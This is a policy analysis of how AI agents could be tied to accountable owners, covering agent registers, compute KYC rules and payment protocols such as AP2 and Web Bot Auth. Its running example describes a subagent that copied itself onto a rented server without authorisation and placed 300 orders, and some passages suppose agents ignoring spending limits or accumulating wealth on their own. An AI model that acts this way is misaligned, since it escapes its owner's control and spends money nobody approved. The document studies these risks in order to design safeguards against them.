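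A country that earns fees by registering foreign-owned ships has a reason to ask the owners few questions. Some of these countries accepted shell companies as owners and did little to check the condition of ships or the treatment of crews. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

European countries could inspect the ships that came to their ports, even though they could not close Liberia's register. In 1982, 14 maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Their inspectors board foreign ships, check them against international standards, and detain dangerous ones until the owner has made repairs. Ships whose flag state never signed the relevant treaty get no easier treatment. The authorities share their results, inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor record,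 and can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

Flying a badly ranked flag therefore became expensive, and some of the large open registers improved. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been among the better-ranked flags for years. Inspectors can also track a ship when it changes flags, because it keeps the same International Maritime Organization number for life.

Port inspection has much less effect on ships that avoid strict ports. Since 2022, many old tankers carrying Russian oil have sailed under the flags of countries that provide little oversight, and some have claimed the flag of a country that never registered them.

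Much of this could happen with agents. A small country could sell entries for $10 each without checking the owners, and a fake registry would need little more than a website. An agent could also act much faster than a ship. The import company's copy placed 300 orders in five hours, about as long as a thorough ship inspection might take. Detaining one instance would achieve little if another instance had the same key.

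Sellers and payment firms could check agents when they make purchases, much as ports inspect visiting ships. An agent can run anywhere, but to buy goods it needs a seller, a way to pay and a delivery address. Sellers and payment firms can check a credential in well under a second, and they can hold the goods or the money. They can't inspect the owner the way a port inspector examines a hull, so they would mostly have to judge the register. They could record how often each register failed to produce an owner after a valid complaint, share the results, and demand payment in advance from agents on the worst registers.

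The Paris authorities rank ships' flags on three years of inspections. That would be too slow for agent registers, because a dishonest operator could open one in an afternoon, sell entries for a month and then start again under another name. Sellers should therefore treat agents from an unknown register as unregistered until that register has a track record.

Assigning an agent to a country by where its owner is located, instead of where the agent runs, also helps. When the seventh subagent started a copy abroad, the import company didn't move, so the company's entry in its home register was still correct, even if the third provider's country had no register. Owners can set up companies abroad, but this usually takes days, and the registrar can ask who controls them.

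### Registers that do not trust each other

Even countries with honest registers may refuse to help each other identify owners. Suppose courts can restrain the police in country X but not in country Y. An agent registered in X fails to pay a seller in Y, and Y's authorities ask for the owner's name. According to He and colleagues, X must refuse unless the request meets X's own standard of due process. They predict that, as a result, the agent economy "fragments at the rule-of-law boundary". They suggest judging the prediction by which countries eventually agree to recognise each other's agent identities. No such agreements exist yet.

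The prediction is convincing for private people, because a government that could trace any foreign agent to its owner could look for exiled critics by claiming that their agents owed money. It is less convincing for companies, whose names are often public anyway. Country X could name the import company but refuse to name an individual.

Trade could also continue where tracing stopped, because a seller paid in advance has no debt to recover, and a bank that both sides trust could guarantee payment. A partial split is therefore more likely, with agents buying across the boundary but getting credit only on their own side. Shipping has avoided a sharper split partly because an inspector can examine a ship without trusting the country that registered it. A seller can't examine an unknown owner, so agent registers depend more on trust between states than ship registers do.

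### The proposals side by side

The proposals differ most in whether they lead to a legal person at all. "Offspring" here means subagents and copies.

| Proposal | What gets the number | Who issues it | Link to the owner | Offspring | Who can trace | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance IDs (Chan and colleagues) | Each instance | The company that runs the AI system | Included only where stakes are high | Own IDs, which can list parents and children | The issuer, and perhaps only authorities | Research proposal from 2024 |
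| Estonia's agent code | A person's agents as a group | The state | Tied to the person's own code | Can act under the same code | The state, through its register | Cabinet approved the bill; no known vote in parliament |
| Agent Identity Registry System (Drake) | An "independently accountable actor" | One registry operator, through competing registrars | Not required | Can use the actor's key; no separate entry needed | A registrar, if it collected contact details | Individual IETF draft; beta service |
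| Agent registry (Hadfield and colleagues) | Each agent, with a different pseudonym for each counterparty | A registry | Registry or escrow holder knows the legal person | Meant to cover very short-lived agents; rules still open | The registry, on request or after due process | Proposal from a 2026 workshop |
| Binding Agent ID (Lin and colleagues) | A program with particular settings and a particular user | The owner's software, after an institution checks the owner | Proved without showing the name | An exact copy has the same fingerprints | The institution that checked the owner | Research prototype |
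| Blockchain identifiers (Ramil and colleagues) | Each agent's public key | The agent's software; a blockchain records it | The owner signs a credential | Definition covers one step of delegation | Whoever can identify the owner's key | Research proposal |
| Chinese split record (He and colleagues) | Each agent with its own key | State bodies | A reference number that the police ministry can match to a name | Subagents can share the parent's key and number | A legal authority that compels two agencies | Built; no public report of a launch |
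| Entra Agent ID (Microsoft) | An agent in a customer's directory | The customer's administrators | The customer's account | Depends on how the customer sets them up | The customer; Microsoft as far as the account | Commercial product |
| Agent Name Service (Linux Foundation) | An agent with a domain name | Built on the domain name system | Whoever controls the domain | Could get names under the same domain | The domain registrar, as with a website | Open standard; joined the foundation in November |
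| ERC-8004 (Ethereum) | Whatever a wallet holder registers | A program on a blockchain | A wallet, with no name required | No automatic entry | Anyone, as far as the wallet | In use; about 2.36 million registrations |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture (Blycha and colleagues) | Each AI system | An independent registry | One or more legal persons | Copies count as agents | Depends on rules for the registry that are still open | Research proposal |

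## Checking who rents computing power

Even an unregistered copy needs a computer to run on, and the import company's seventh subagent got one by renting a server from a third provider. If the law had required that provider to identify its customers, the provider could have asked whom the subagent was acting for and might have warned the company.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules already require banks to verify who their customers are and to watch for suspicious use. Researchers and governments have tried to extend these rules to companies that rent out computing power, or *compute*. Most of these efforts target people who train very large AI models, or Chinese companies that can't legally buy the best American chips. They miss agents like the copy, which need far less computing power.

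### What cloud companies could copy from banks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the duties of American banks for cloud companies.

| Duty | What a bank does | What a cloud company could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the customer | Asks for a name and address and checks them | Does the same, and looks the company up in official registers |
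| Find the real owner | Asks who controls the customer or owns a large share of it | Does the same, and asks whether the customer will rent the machines out to others |
| Screen | Compares the names with sanctions lists | Also checks lists of organisations that may not have advanced chips |
| Monitor | Looks for payments that don't fit the customer | Looks for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose |
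| Report | Tells the government about suspicious activity | Tells the government about high-risk customers |

Monitoring is the hardest of these to copy. A bank sees every payment, but a cloud company mostly sees how many machines a customer rents, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. Many providers promise not to look further, and some sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing the customer's data. A provider can therefore tell that someone rented eight AI chips for a week, but can't easily tell whether the chips were running an agent.

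The banks' experience also shows that such rules need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators didn't enforce the banks' reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts.

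### A threshold for training runs

Egan and Heim wanted the full checks to apply only to very large customers. They suggested a starting threshold equal to the computing used to train models like GPT-4. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model and cost an estimated $50 million to train. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate how many operations a customer has run without seeing the customer's data. A provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

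A developer could still split a job equally among three providers and stay below the first warning at each. To catch this, Egan and Heim suggest that providers use private set intersection, a method that shows two companies which customers they have in common without revealing the others. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance.

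The scheme covers training but not the computing needed to run a finished model. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to get more computing power, for instance to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This is close to the import company's problem, but a check that starts at roughly $50 million of computing would never apply to the copy's server. Their paper also suggests lighter checks for all cloud customers, based on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021.

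### The American plan to identify foreign customers

The 2021 order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed them in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack someone, and quickly move to other servers.

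Because hackers don't need large machines, the identity checks covered any amount of computing power, including free trials and *virtual private servers*, which are slices of a physical machine that often rent for a few dollars a month. Providers would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. They would have to verify identities only for foreign customers and for foreigners who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would keep the verification records for two years.

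Another part of the proposal would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation didn't affect the 2021 order, so the department could still go ahead with the identity checks, but it doesn't seem to have done so. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, and no final rule or formal withdrawal had turned up by early December 2026.

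i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had objected that the proposal gave no coherent scope for the covered services, barely explained what an adequate identification programme would contain, and misjudged what providers can find out about their customers. The group wanted the department to promote the industry's own anti-abuse programmes first.

The proposal already did part of this by letting providers with good enough practices against abuse apply for an exemption from the identity checks. That may be sensible for stopping hackers, but it would be a mistake in a system meant to find owners, because a provider can shut down an abusive server very quickly and still not know who rented it.

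### Export rules on AI chips

The United States also restricts where advanced chips can go. From 2009, BIS took the view that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore use the same chip over the internet in a data centre abroad.

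A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

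"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 such chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

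The rule requires data centres to find out where their larger customers are headquartered. Its purpose is to keep certain countries from getting chips, and it doesn't create a record of who rents what computing power.

An earlier American rule comes closer to KYC. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer has to check its own customers, including anyone who will use the chips remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. The bill also needs the Senate's approval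 to become law.

Neither the EU nor Britain seems to have a general rule that makes cloud companies verify who rents a server. The EU's AI Act imposes duties above a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but they fall on the company that trains the model. China's Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, has required real identities from users of many internet services since 2017, and the large Chinese cloud companies ask for a real-name check before they rent out a server in mainland China.

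| Rule or proposal | Meant to catch | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Developers of the most powerful AI models | About the computing used to train GPT-4 | Research proposal from 2023 |
| BIS's plan for foreign customers | Foreign hackers on rented servers | None for identity checks | Proposed in January 2024, never made final |
| American rule on chips sold to China | Barred users who rent time on those chips | Covers chips up to the H200 | Final rule since January 2026 |
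| American rule on remote access | Chinese companies that use restricted chips in other countries | About 750 chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of very capable models | 10²⁵ operations in training | In force |
| Chinese real-name rules | Anonymous users | None | In force |

### How much computing an agent needs

Suppose somebody rents eight AI chips for a year. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and on average the software uses 40% of that. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chips perform

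8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 10²³ operations.

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report most training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The eight chips would need about a thousand years to perform that many, and they amount to only about 1% of the threshold in the November rule. But they could run a capable open-weight model all year, with many agents working at once. A 2025 US rule on chip exports, since rescinded, exempted up to 26,900,000 units a year per buyer as a low amount of computing, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That limit equals nearly 1,700 of the same chips.

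An agent that calls a model over the internet doesn't need to rent AI chips. Its own server only has to store its memory, load web pages, and pass text to and from the company that runs the model. A virtual server for $5 a month can do this.

The model's share of the work is small too. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter (one of the numbers in its weights) for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each of the copy's 300 orders takes 100,000 tokens. The total is

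2 × 10¹¹ × 300 × 10⁵ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about one part in 17 million of the threshold in the 2023 order. All of it happens on the model company's machines.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a purchasing agent needs about the same server as a small web shop. A threshold low enough to include the agent would include nearly everyone who rents a server. A threshold can single out large training runs because very few customers rent close to that much computing power. For agents, the check has to depend on who is renting or what they are allowed to do.

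### False accounts

Companies that sell AI services already have trouble with customers who lie about who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look odd for an ordinary business.

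Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported in January 2023 that one group had opened more than 130,000 accounts at several cloud services to get free computing time. When BIS asked cloud providers in 2021 what they required from a new customer, they usually named an email address and a way to pay.

Some model companies now ask for more. In April 2025, OpenAI began to require a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use some of its more capable models in their own software. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under that rule, verifying 24,000 accounts within 90 days would take IDs from 24,000 people. Paying each stand-in $500, the price assumed earlier, would cost $12 million, and all of them would have to be recruited without anyone noticing.

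This should deter most people who want thousands of accounts. It does much less against an unauthorised copy, which needs only one account and can open it in its real owner's name.

### Where to put the check

The most thorough option is to verify every customer before renting out even the smallest server. An agent has no passport or face to check, so somebody at the import company would have to complete the verification and would learn that the subagent was trying to rent a server. This would inconvenience a company whose agents are supposed to work overnight, but it would have exposed the copy before its first order. However, the check applies only when an agent opens a new account. The company already had accounts with two providers, and if the seventh subagent had rented another server from one of them, nobody would have repeated the check.

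Another option is to require a registered number whenever an agent itself rents a server. The agent would present its delegation chain, and the provider would check the company's entry in the register and confirm that the chain allowed the rental. Hadfield and colleagues similarly suggest that agents might have to give more than an ID before renting AI chips. The requirement should also cover ordinary servers, since an agent can do a lot of harm from one.

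This takes less than a second and also works for existing accounts. But an agent can fill in the order form as if it were a person, and the provider may not notice. A provider can do more when the request comes through an API, the interface that software uses to rent machines automatically. It could refuse such requests unless they included a registered agent's number or the name of a person who takes responsibility for the program. Companies have rented machines with ordinary scripts for many years, so most requests would probably include a person's name.

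*Resellers* buy computing power from a large provider and rent it out in smaller pieces. They need the same duties as other providers, because otherwise the large provider knows only the reseller. BIS proposed to treat American resellers like any other American provider, and to make providers require their foreign resellers to check customers' identities. It considered exempting small companies but decided against it, because attackers could use them. The duties would be a heavy burden for some small companies. BIS had no count of resellers in this market, but about 99% of the roughly 1,800 American companies in the closest official category had fewer than 500 employees.

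Checks at companies that sell access to models are more promising than the server rules suggest. The copy needed an answer from a model at every step, wherever it ran. If it used the import company's API key, the model company already knew which customer to contact and could have stopped the copy by refusing the key. That would also have stopped every other instance using it.

BIS's proposal would probably not have covered companies that only sell a model's answers, because it applied to services on which customers can run software of their choice. A duty on model companies would miss agents that run on open-weight models, so it can't replace a check on servers. But for agents that use large companies' models, it would involve far fewer businesses than a duty on everyone who rents out a machine.

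### Costs and privacy

BIS estimated that its proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate assumed 25 companies, at about $11,000 each, and the high one assumed 1,837, at about $93,000 each. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, which is far more than even BIS's high figure.

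The cost of checking each customer matters more for cheap servers. BIS estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and keep the record. If that time cost $118 an hour, the figure BIS used for an operations manager, each check would cost about $39, or nearly eight months' rent on a $5-a-month server. Automated identity checks are much cheaper, but they can still cost more than the profit on a customer who needs a server for an afternoon.

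Egan and Heim expected little resistance over cost because their scheme would affect only a few customers, who already give the same information to their banks. That argument is convincing for a company that spends $50 million on computing, but not for someone who rents a small server for a personal website and would have to trust a hosting company with a copy of their passport. Small hosts don't have a bank's security budget, and a thief who broke into one could use the documents to open false accounts elsewhere. Some customers, such as a journalist who runs a website for anonymous tips, also have good reasons not to appear in a provider's records.

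BIS made a small concession to such concerns by leaving out national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. A register of owners could do more by giving each person who passes its identity check a credential to show providers instead of a passport. The 20 minutes of work would then happen once per person instead of once per provider.

This still ends anonymous renting. A provider could keep some of it by letting unverified customers pay in advance for a server that shuts down after an hour unless a verified person confirms the rental. In that hour, the copy could have placed about 60 orders, worth $180,000, and then tried to rent another server elsewhere. The provider would have to limit how often it allowed this, which is difficult when it doesn't know who its customers are.

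### Ways around the checks

A person with a good desktop computer can run an agent at home on a downloaded open-weight model, without renting computing power. The shop that sells the computer has no reason to ask what it is for. Only the internet provider and the shop's records would then connect the agent to a person.

A customer can also rent computing power in a country without such rules. Commenters on the American plan warned that foreign customers would leave for providers based elsewhere. The plan excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so a customer might have avoided the checks while staying with the same company. Hadfield and colleagues worry especially about agents with no human principal, which might look for poorly monitored machines to avoid detection. They also consider economy-wide KYC onerous and hard to apply uniformly.

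Banks have a partial answer to this. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards. Its members apply stricter checks to customers from those countries. Egan and Heim propose a similar organisation for computing power. The American plan would have allowed the Commerce Department to restrict or ban accounts for customers from a country where many people used American servers for attacks. That is a blunt measure, because most people who lost their accounts would have done nothing wrong.

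Investigators can also try to identify who rents a server by tracing who paid for it. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a rule American regulators proposed in June 2026, would make companies that issue stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) identify their customers much as banks do.

### What the third provider would have found out

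The seventh subagent needed one small server. What the third provider would have learned about its customer depends on which rule applied.

| Rule that applies | What happens when the subagent asks for a server |
| --- | --- |
| None | The provider takes an email address and a card number |
| American rule on remote access | The same, because a small server contains no restricted chips |
| BIS's plan, with an American provider and an American import company | The provider records the company's name and contact details but doesn't have to verify them |
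| BIS's plan, with an American provider and a foreign import company | The provider verifies the company and its main foreign owners |
| Identity check on every new account | Somebody at the import company has to take part |
| Registered number for agents | The provider checks whether the subagent may rent a server |

The registered number would have worked best here, provided the subagent showed it and the company's grant was specific enough. The subagent could place orders of up to $4,000 each, so a grant that only set a spending limit would have allowed it to rent a $5 server. Renting computers should therefore require a separate permission, which most purchasing agents don't need.

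A provider that can't check permissions could at least notify the company when an agent rents a server in the company's name. If the notice had arrived as the copy started and the company had taken an hour to cancel the seventh subagent's grant, ten-minute credentials would have limited the copy to 70 orders, worth about $210,000, instead of 300. The notice has to go to the address in the register, because the subagent could have entered any address in the provider's form.

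## Checking an agent when it browses, buys and pays

Suppose the import company's seventh subagent has to buy $3,000 worth of cardboard boxes. It opens a seller's website, fills a basket, goes to the checkout and pays through the company's bank. The seller, the card network and the bank can each check whose agent it is and what it may do. The copy went through the same steps 300 times with the same files, so a useful check has to require something that those files can't supply.

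### At the website

Web requests usually carry a short label, the User-Agent, which names the program that sent them. The label is plain text, so a thief's program can send the label of a well-known shopping assistant. Many legitimate agents also send a misleading label, because they control an ordinary browser such as Chromium and use its label so that pages display properly. A site can also check the network address, but an agent on a rented server uses an address that belongs to the cloud company.

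Engineers at Google and at Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, are working on a signed replacement called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The company that provides the agent publishes a public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site and an expiry time, and the request normally includes the address of the public key.
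3. The site fetches the public key, or uses one it has saved, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site can admit, slow down or block all traffic from that provider's address.

The provider can replace its key without losing its reputation, because sites tie that reputation to its web address. A site can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

A valid signature shows only that the sender has a key published at that address. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't reveal who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent with a bad record can move to a new address. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, since it is meant for honest agents whose operators want sites to recognise them.

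The minimum signature is also too weak to protect orders. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. A shop that takes orders this way should require the agent to sign the page address, a number used only once, and a hash of the order.

The copy could sign only if the subagent had the key in its files. If the agent's provider kept the key on its own servers, the copy on the third provider's machine couldn't sign. But then it would look like any other unsigned visitor, and a shop that turned away unsigned visitors would turn away its human customers too.

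Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same signature standard, but Visa approves each agent before it gets a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent then sends a shop its purpose, such as looking at a product or buying it, and data on whether the shop already knows the customer. It can also send payment information. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests it with the agent's public key. Visa's approval probably applies to a shopping service as a whole, since Visa could hardly vet every customer's assistant separately. Digital Transactions reports that Cloudflare is working with Mastercard and American Express on a similar use of Web Bot Auth.

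### At the checkout

A shop that recognises an agent still doesn't know what the agent's owner wanted to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this problem, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

AP2 relies on *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user allows. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the companies that move the money the amount and the payee. If the user is present, they approve the final basket. To let the agent buy without them, they instead sign an "open" mandate with limits, which the agent completes later.

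In an example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent may buy one pair of gold sneakers in a women's size 9 from a single shop. The price limit is $200 and the mandate lasts an hour. The purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits. A screen that the AI model doesn't control shows them to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
2. The signed open mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who steals only the mandate can't use it.
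3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs the basket.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a fingerprint of the signed basket, which ties them to this purchase.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details, and sometimes the card network, compares the payment with the limits and releases a payment token.
6. The shop checks that this is the basket it signed and that the items are allowed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
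7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary program code must check the agent's limits, because an AI model might misread a limit or be manipulated into ignoring it. If the code doesn't recognise a limit, the check fails, and the merchant can ask the user to approve the purchase in person.

The item limit lists exact product numbers, so nobody has to decide whether printer paper counts as an office supply. But the owner has to know the products in advance, which is easy when the agent is buying a particular pair of sneakers and hard when its job is to find the cheapest boxes. The import company could leave out the item limit, but then the mandate would restrict only the money, the dates and perhaps the sellers.

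Subagents are a bigger problem because the current version of AP2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. Somebody at the import company would have to approve a mandate for each of the 12 subagents, or the subagents would have to share the purchasing agent's key, which has all the drawbacks of sharing a password.

A merchant also has to trust whoever vouches for the user. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. An outside issuer, such as a bank, can give the user a digital credential for signing mandates. Or the company that provides the agent can ask for the user's approval and sign the mandate itself, in which case merchants have to decide which of these companies to trust. In one of AP2's examples, the user's credential shows the last four digits of a card, the card network and a reference number, but not a name. A merchant looking for the owner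 would have to ask the card's issuer.

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents "agentic tokens" that stand in for a card number (Mastercard, 2025). In March 2026 Mastercard and Google added Verifiable Intent, which is designed to work with AP2. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), describes it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase. The cardholder first has to pass a biometric check, according to the FIDO Alliance.

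According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the credential that ties a person to a card lasts about a year. The user's instructions last about 15 minutes if the user is present, and between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent is working alone. Thirty days is a long time for a copy of the agent to have valid instructions. The specification is still a draft, version 0.1, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*.

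### Keeping a running total

A limit on each order doesn't cap total spending. Schrock (2026) points out in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token can't enforce a shared budget by itself either.

AP2 tells an agent not to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. A copy that has escaped its owner's control may ignore this rule. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats such reuse as "double spend" and lets payment companies reject overlapping mandates, but doesn't require them to.

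For repeat purchases, AP2 also has a budget limit. A payment of *x* passes only if

*S* + *x* ≤ *B*,

where *S* is the amount already spent under the mandate and *B* is the budget. The payment company has to know *S*, which is easy if every purchase goes through it. If the agent has cards from two companies, each may see only half of the spending.

In September 2026, EMVCo, which writes the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for a shared record. Its proposed "Intent Services" would let the companies involved in a payment look up what the customer allowed and how much of it the agent has used. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries and goes over the limit on its fourth purchase. The card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong, so today's checks might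 not catch the overspending.

The framework is voluntary. A shared record would contain a lot of information about what people buy, so it would need the same protection as an ownership register. EMVCo may later work on a standard way to signal to a bank that an agent made a purchase.

### Who bears the loss

None of these protocols specifies who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. AP2 describes how to check the mandates and receipts in a dispute but leaves the dispute process to others. Fourez promises an audit trail for resolving disputes quickly, but the trail also provides only evidence.

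The ordinary card rules apply when an agent pays by card. When somebody uses a stolen card number online, the seller usually has to return the money. If the cardholder's bank confirmed the purchase with an extra check, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone, the bank usually bears the loss instead. Disputes often depend on whether the cardholder authorised the payment, which is harder to establish with an agent because its owner may have approved the agent without approving the purchase.

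Mandates should help in the simpler cases. A cardholder who signed a limit of $200 will find it hard to deny authorizing a $199 purchase. If the agent paid $900, whoever checked the mandate should have stopped it. The copy is a harder case, since each of its 300 orders could fit a valid mandate. The sellers could show that they followed the rules, and so could a payment company that had chosen not to check for reuse. The card networks would do better to make that check compulsory and put the loss on any payment company that skips it.

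### When the customer is a company

The card schemes are mostly designed for consumers. A seller that gets an order from a company's agent needs to know that the company exists and that somebody with authority sent the agent.

The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that financial regulators already use to identify companies and other organisations. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the LEI system, which has a digitally signed version called the verifiable LEI (vLEI). *AGTP-LEI* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, explains that GLEIF accredits issuers, which give credentials to companies. Further credentials show which people may act for the company and in what role.

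GLEIF's discussion paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending this to agents with "Agent Mandate Credentials". A seller could follow the signatures from the import company to its purchasing manager and then to the agent, and see that the agent may place orders of up to $4,000 from Monday to Friday.

GLEIF argues that the organisation deploying an agent stays responsible for it under existing law, and that what is missing is a practical way to prove who authorised what. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion, but it openly acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that companies may have to issue and cancel credentials constantly because agents are likely to work in groups on short tasks. A system that needs an outside issuer at every step would struggle to keep up. It makes sense for an outside issuer to vouch for the company, and for the company to sign its agents' credentials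 itself.

An LEI record can name a company's parent companies, but it doesn't identify the people who ultimately own it. A shell company can have a genuine LEI.

| Scheme | What it shows about the agent | What it shows about the person or company | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web Bot Auth | The sender has a key published at a known web address | Nothing | Draft standard |
| AP2 | It has the key named in an open mandate | A user approved the limits, if the merchant trusts whoever vouches for the user | Version 0.2 |
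| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved it | Whether the shop already knows the customer | In use since December 2025, according to GLEIF |
| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | It has a payment token and signed instructions | An issuer has tied the cardholder to the card | Agent Pay in use since December 2025, according to GLEIF; Verifiable Intent specification still a draft |
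| vLEI with an Agent Mandate Credential | Which organisation sent it, and its authority | The organisation exists, and who may act for it | vLEI exists; agent credential proposed |

### At the bank

A bank verifies whoever opens an account, which for the import company means the company and the people who control it. The bank doesn't normally repeat the check when an agent uses the account, and the agent has no legal identity to verify. Payments are therefore made in the company's name whether a clerk, the purchasing agent or the copy sends them.

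This helps find the owner, because the bank has already done the work a register would otherwise have to do, but it helps less in working out what happened. The vLEI could make opening an account easier, and GLEIF has tested this with the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. The credential confirms the company's identity and the authority of the person acting for it, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*. It doesn't identify an agent that uses the account later.

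The company can limit the damage by giving each subagent its own payment token instead of the company's card. Mastercard says its agentic tokens allow controls on individual transactions. If the company's bank also capped each token's total spending at $4,000, the copy could spend only what was left on the seventh subagent's token.

Separate tokens also make a freeze less drastic. Hadfield and colleagues want established procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. Freezing the import company's whole account would stop the copy, but it would also stop the company from paying wages and rent. Freezing one token would stop only one subagent and its copies. A bank should act immediately on a request signed by the owner of record, but it should ask anyone else for evidence, because a rival could otherwise have the company's agents frozen during its busiest week.

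Spending limits don't control how much money an agent collects. Hadfield and colleagues point out that the new payment protocols mostly standardise transactions and don't address this problem. They worry that agents could accumulate wealth faster than regulators can react, either on a criminal's instructions or, in future, on their own initiative. One solution they consider is to restrict which transactions agents may make and require thorough compliance checks first. For an agent that earns money, a bank could also cap the balance and send any excess to the owner.

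### Wallets without a named holder

A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet by itself, without a bank. The blockchain shows the wallet's address and its payments, but not who controls it.

The payment method x402 makes such wallets convenient for agents. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which websites hardly used for decades. An agent asks a server for data, and the server replies with code 402, a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and repeats the request. Once the server has confirmed the payment, it sends the data. The agent doesn't need an account or a name, but it can still have a named owner. For example, AP2 includes a sample in which a user's signed mandate authorises an x402 payment.

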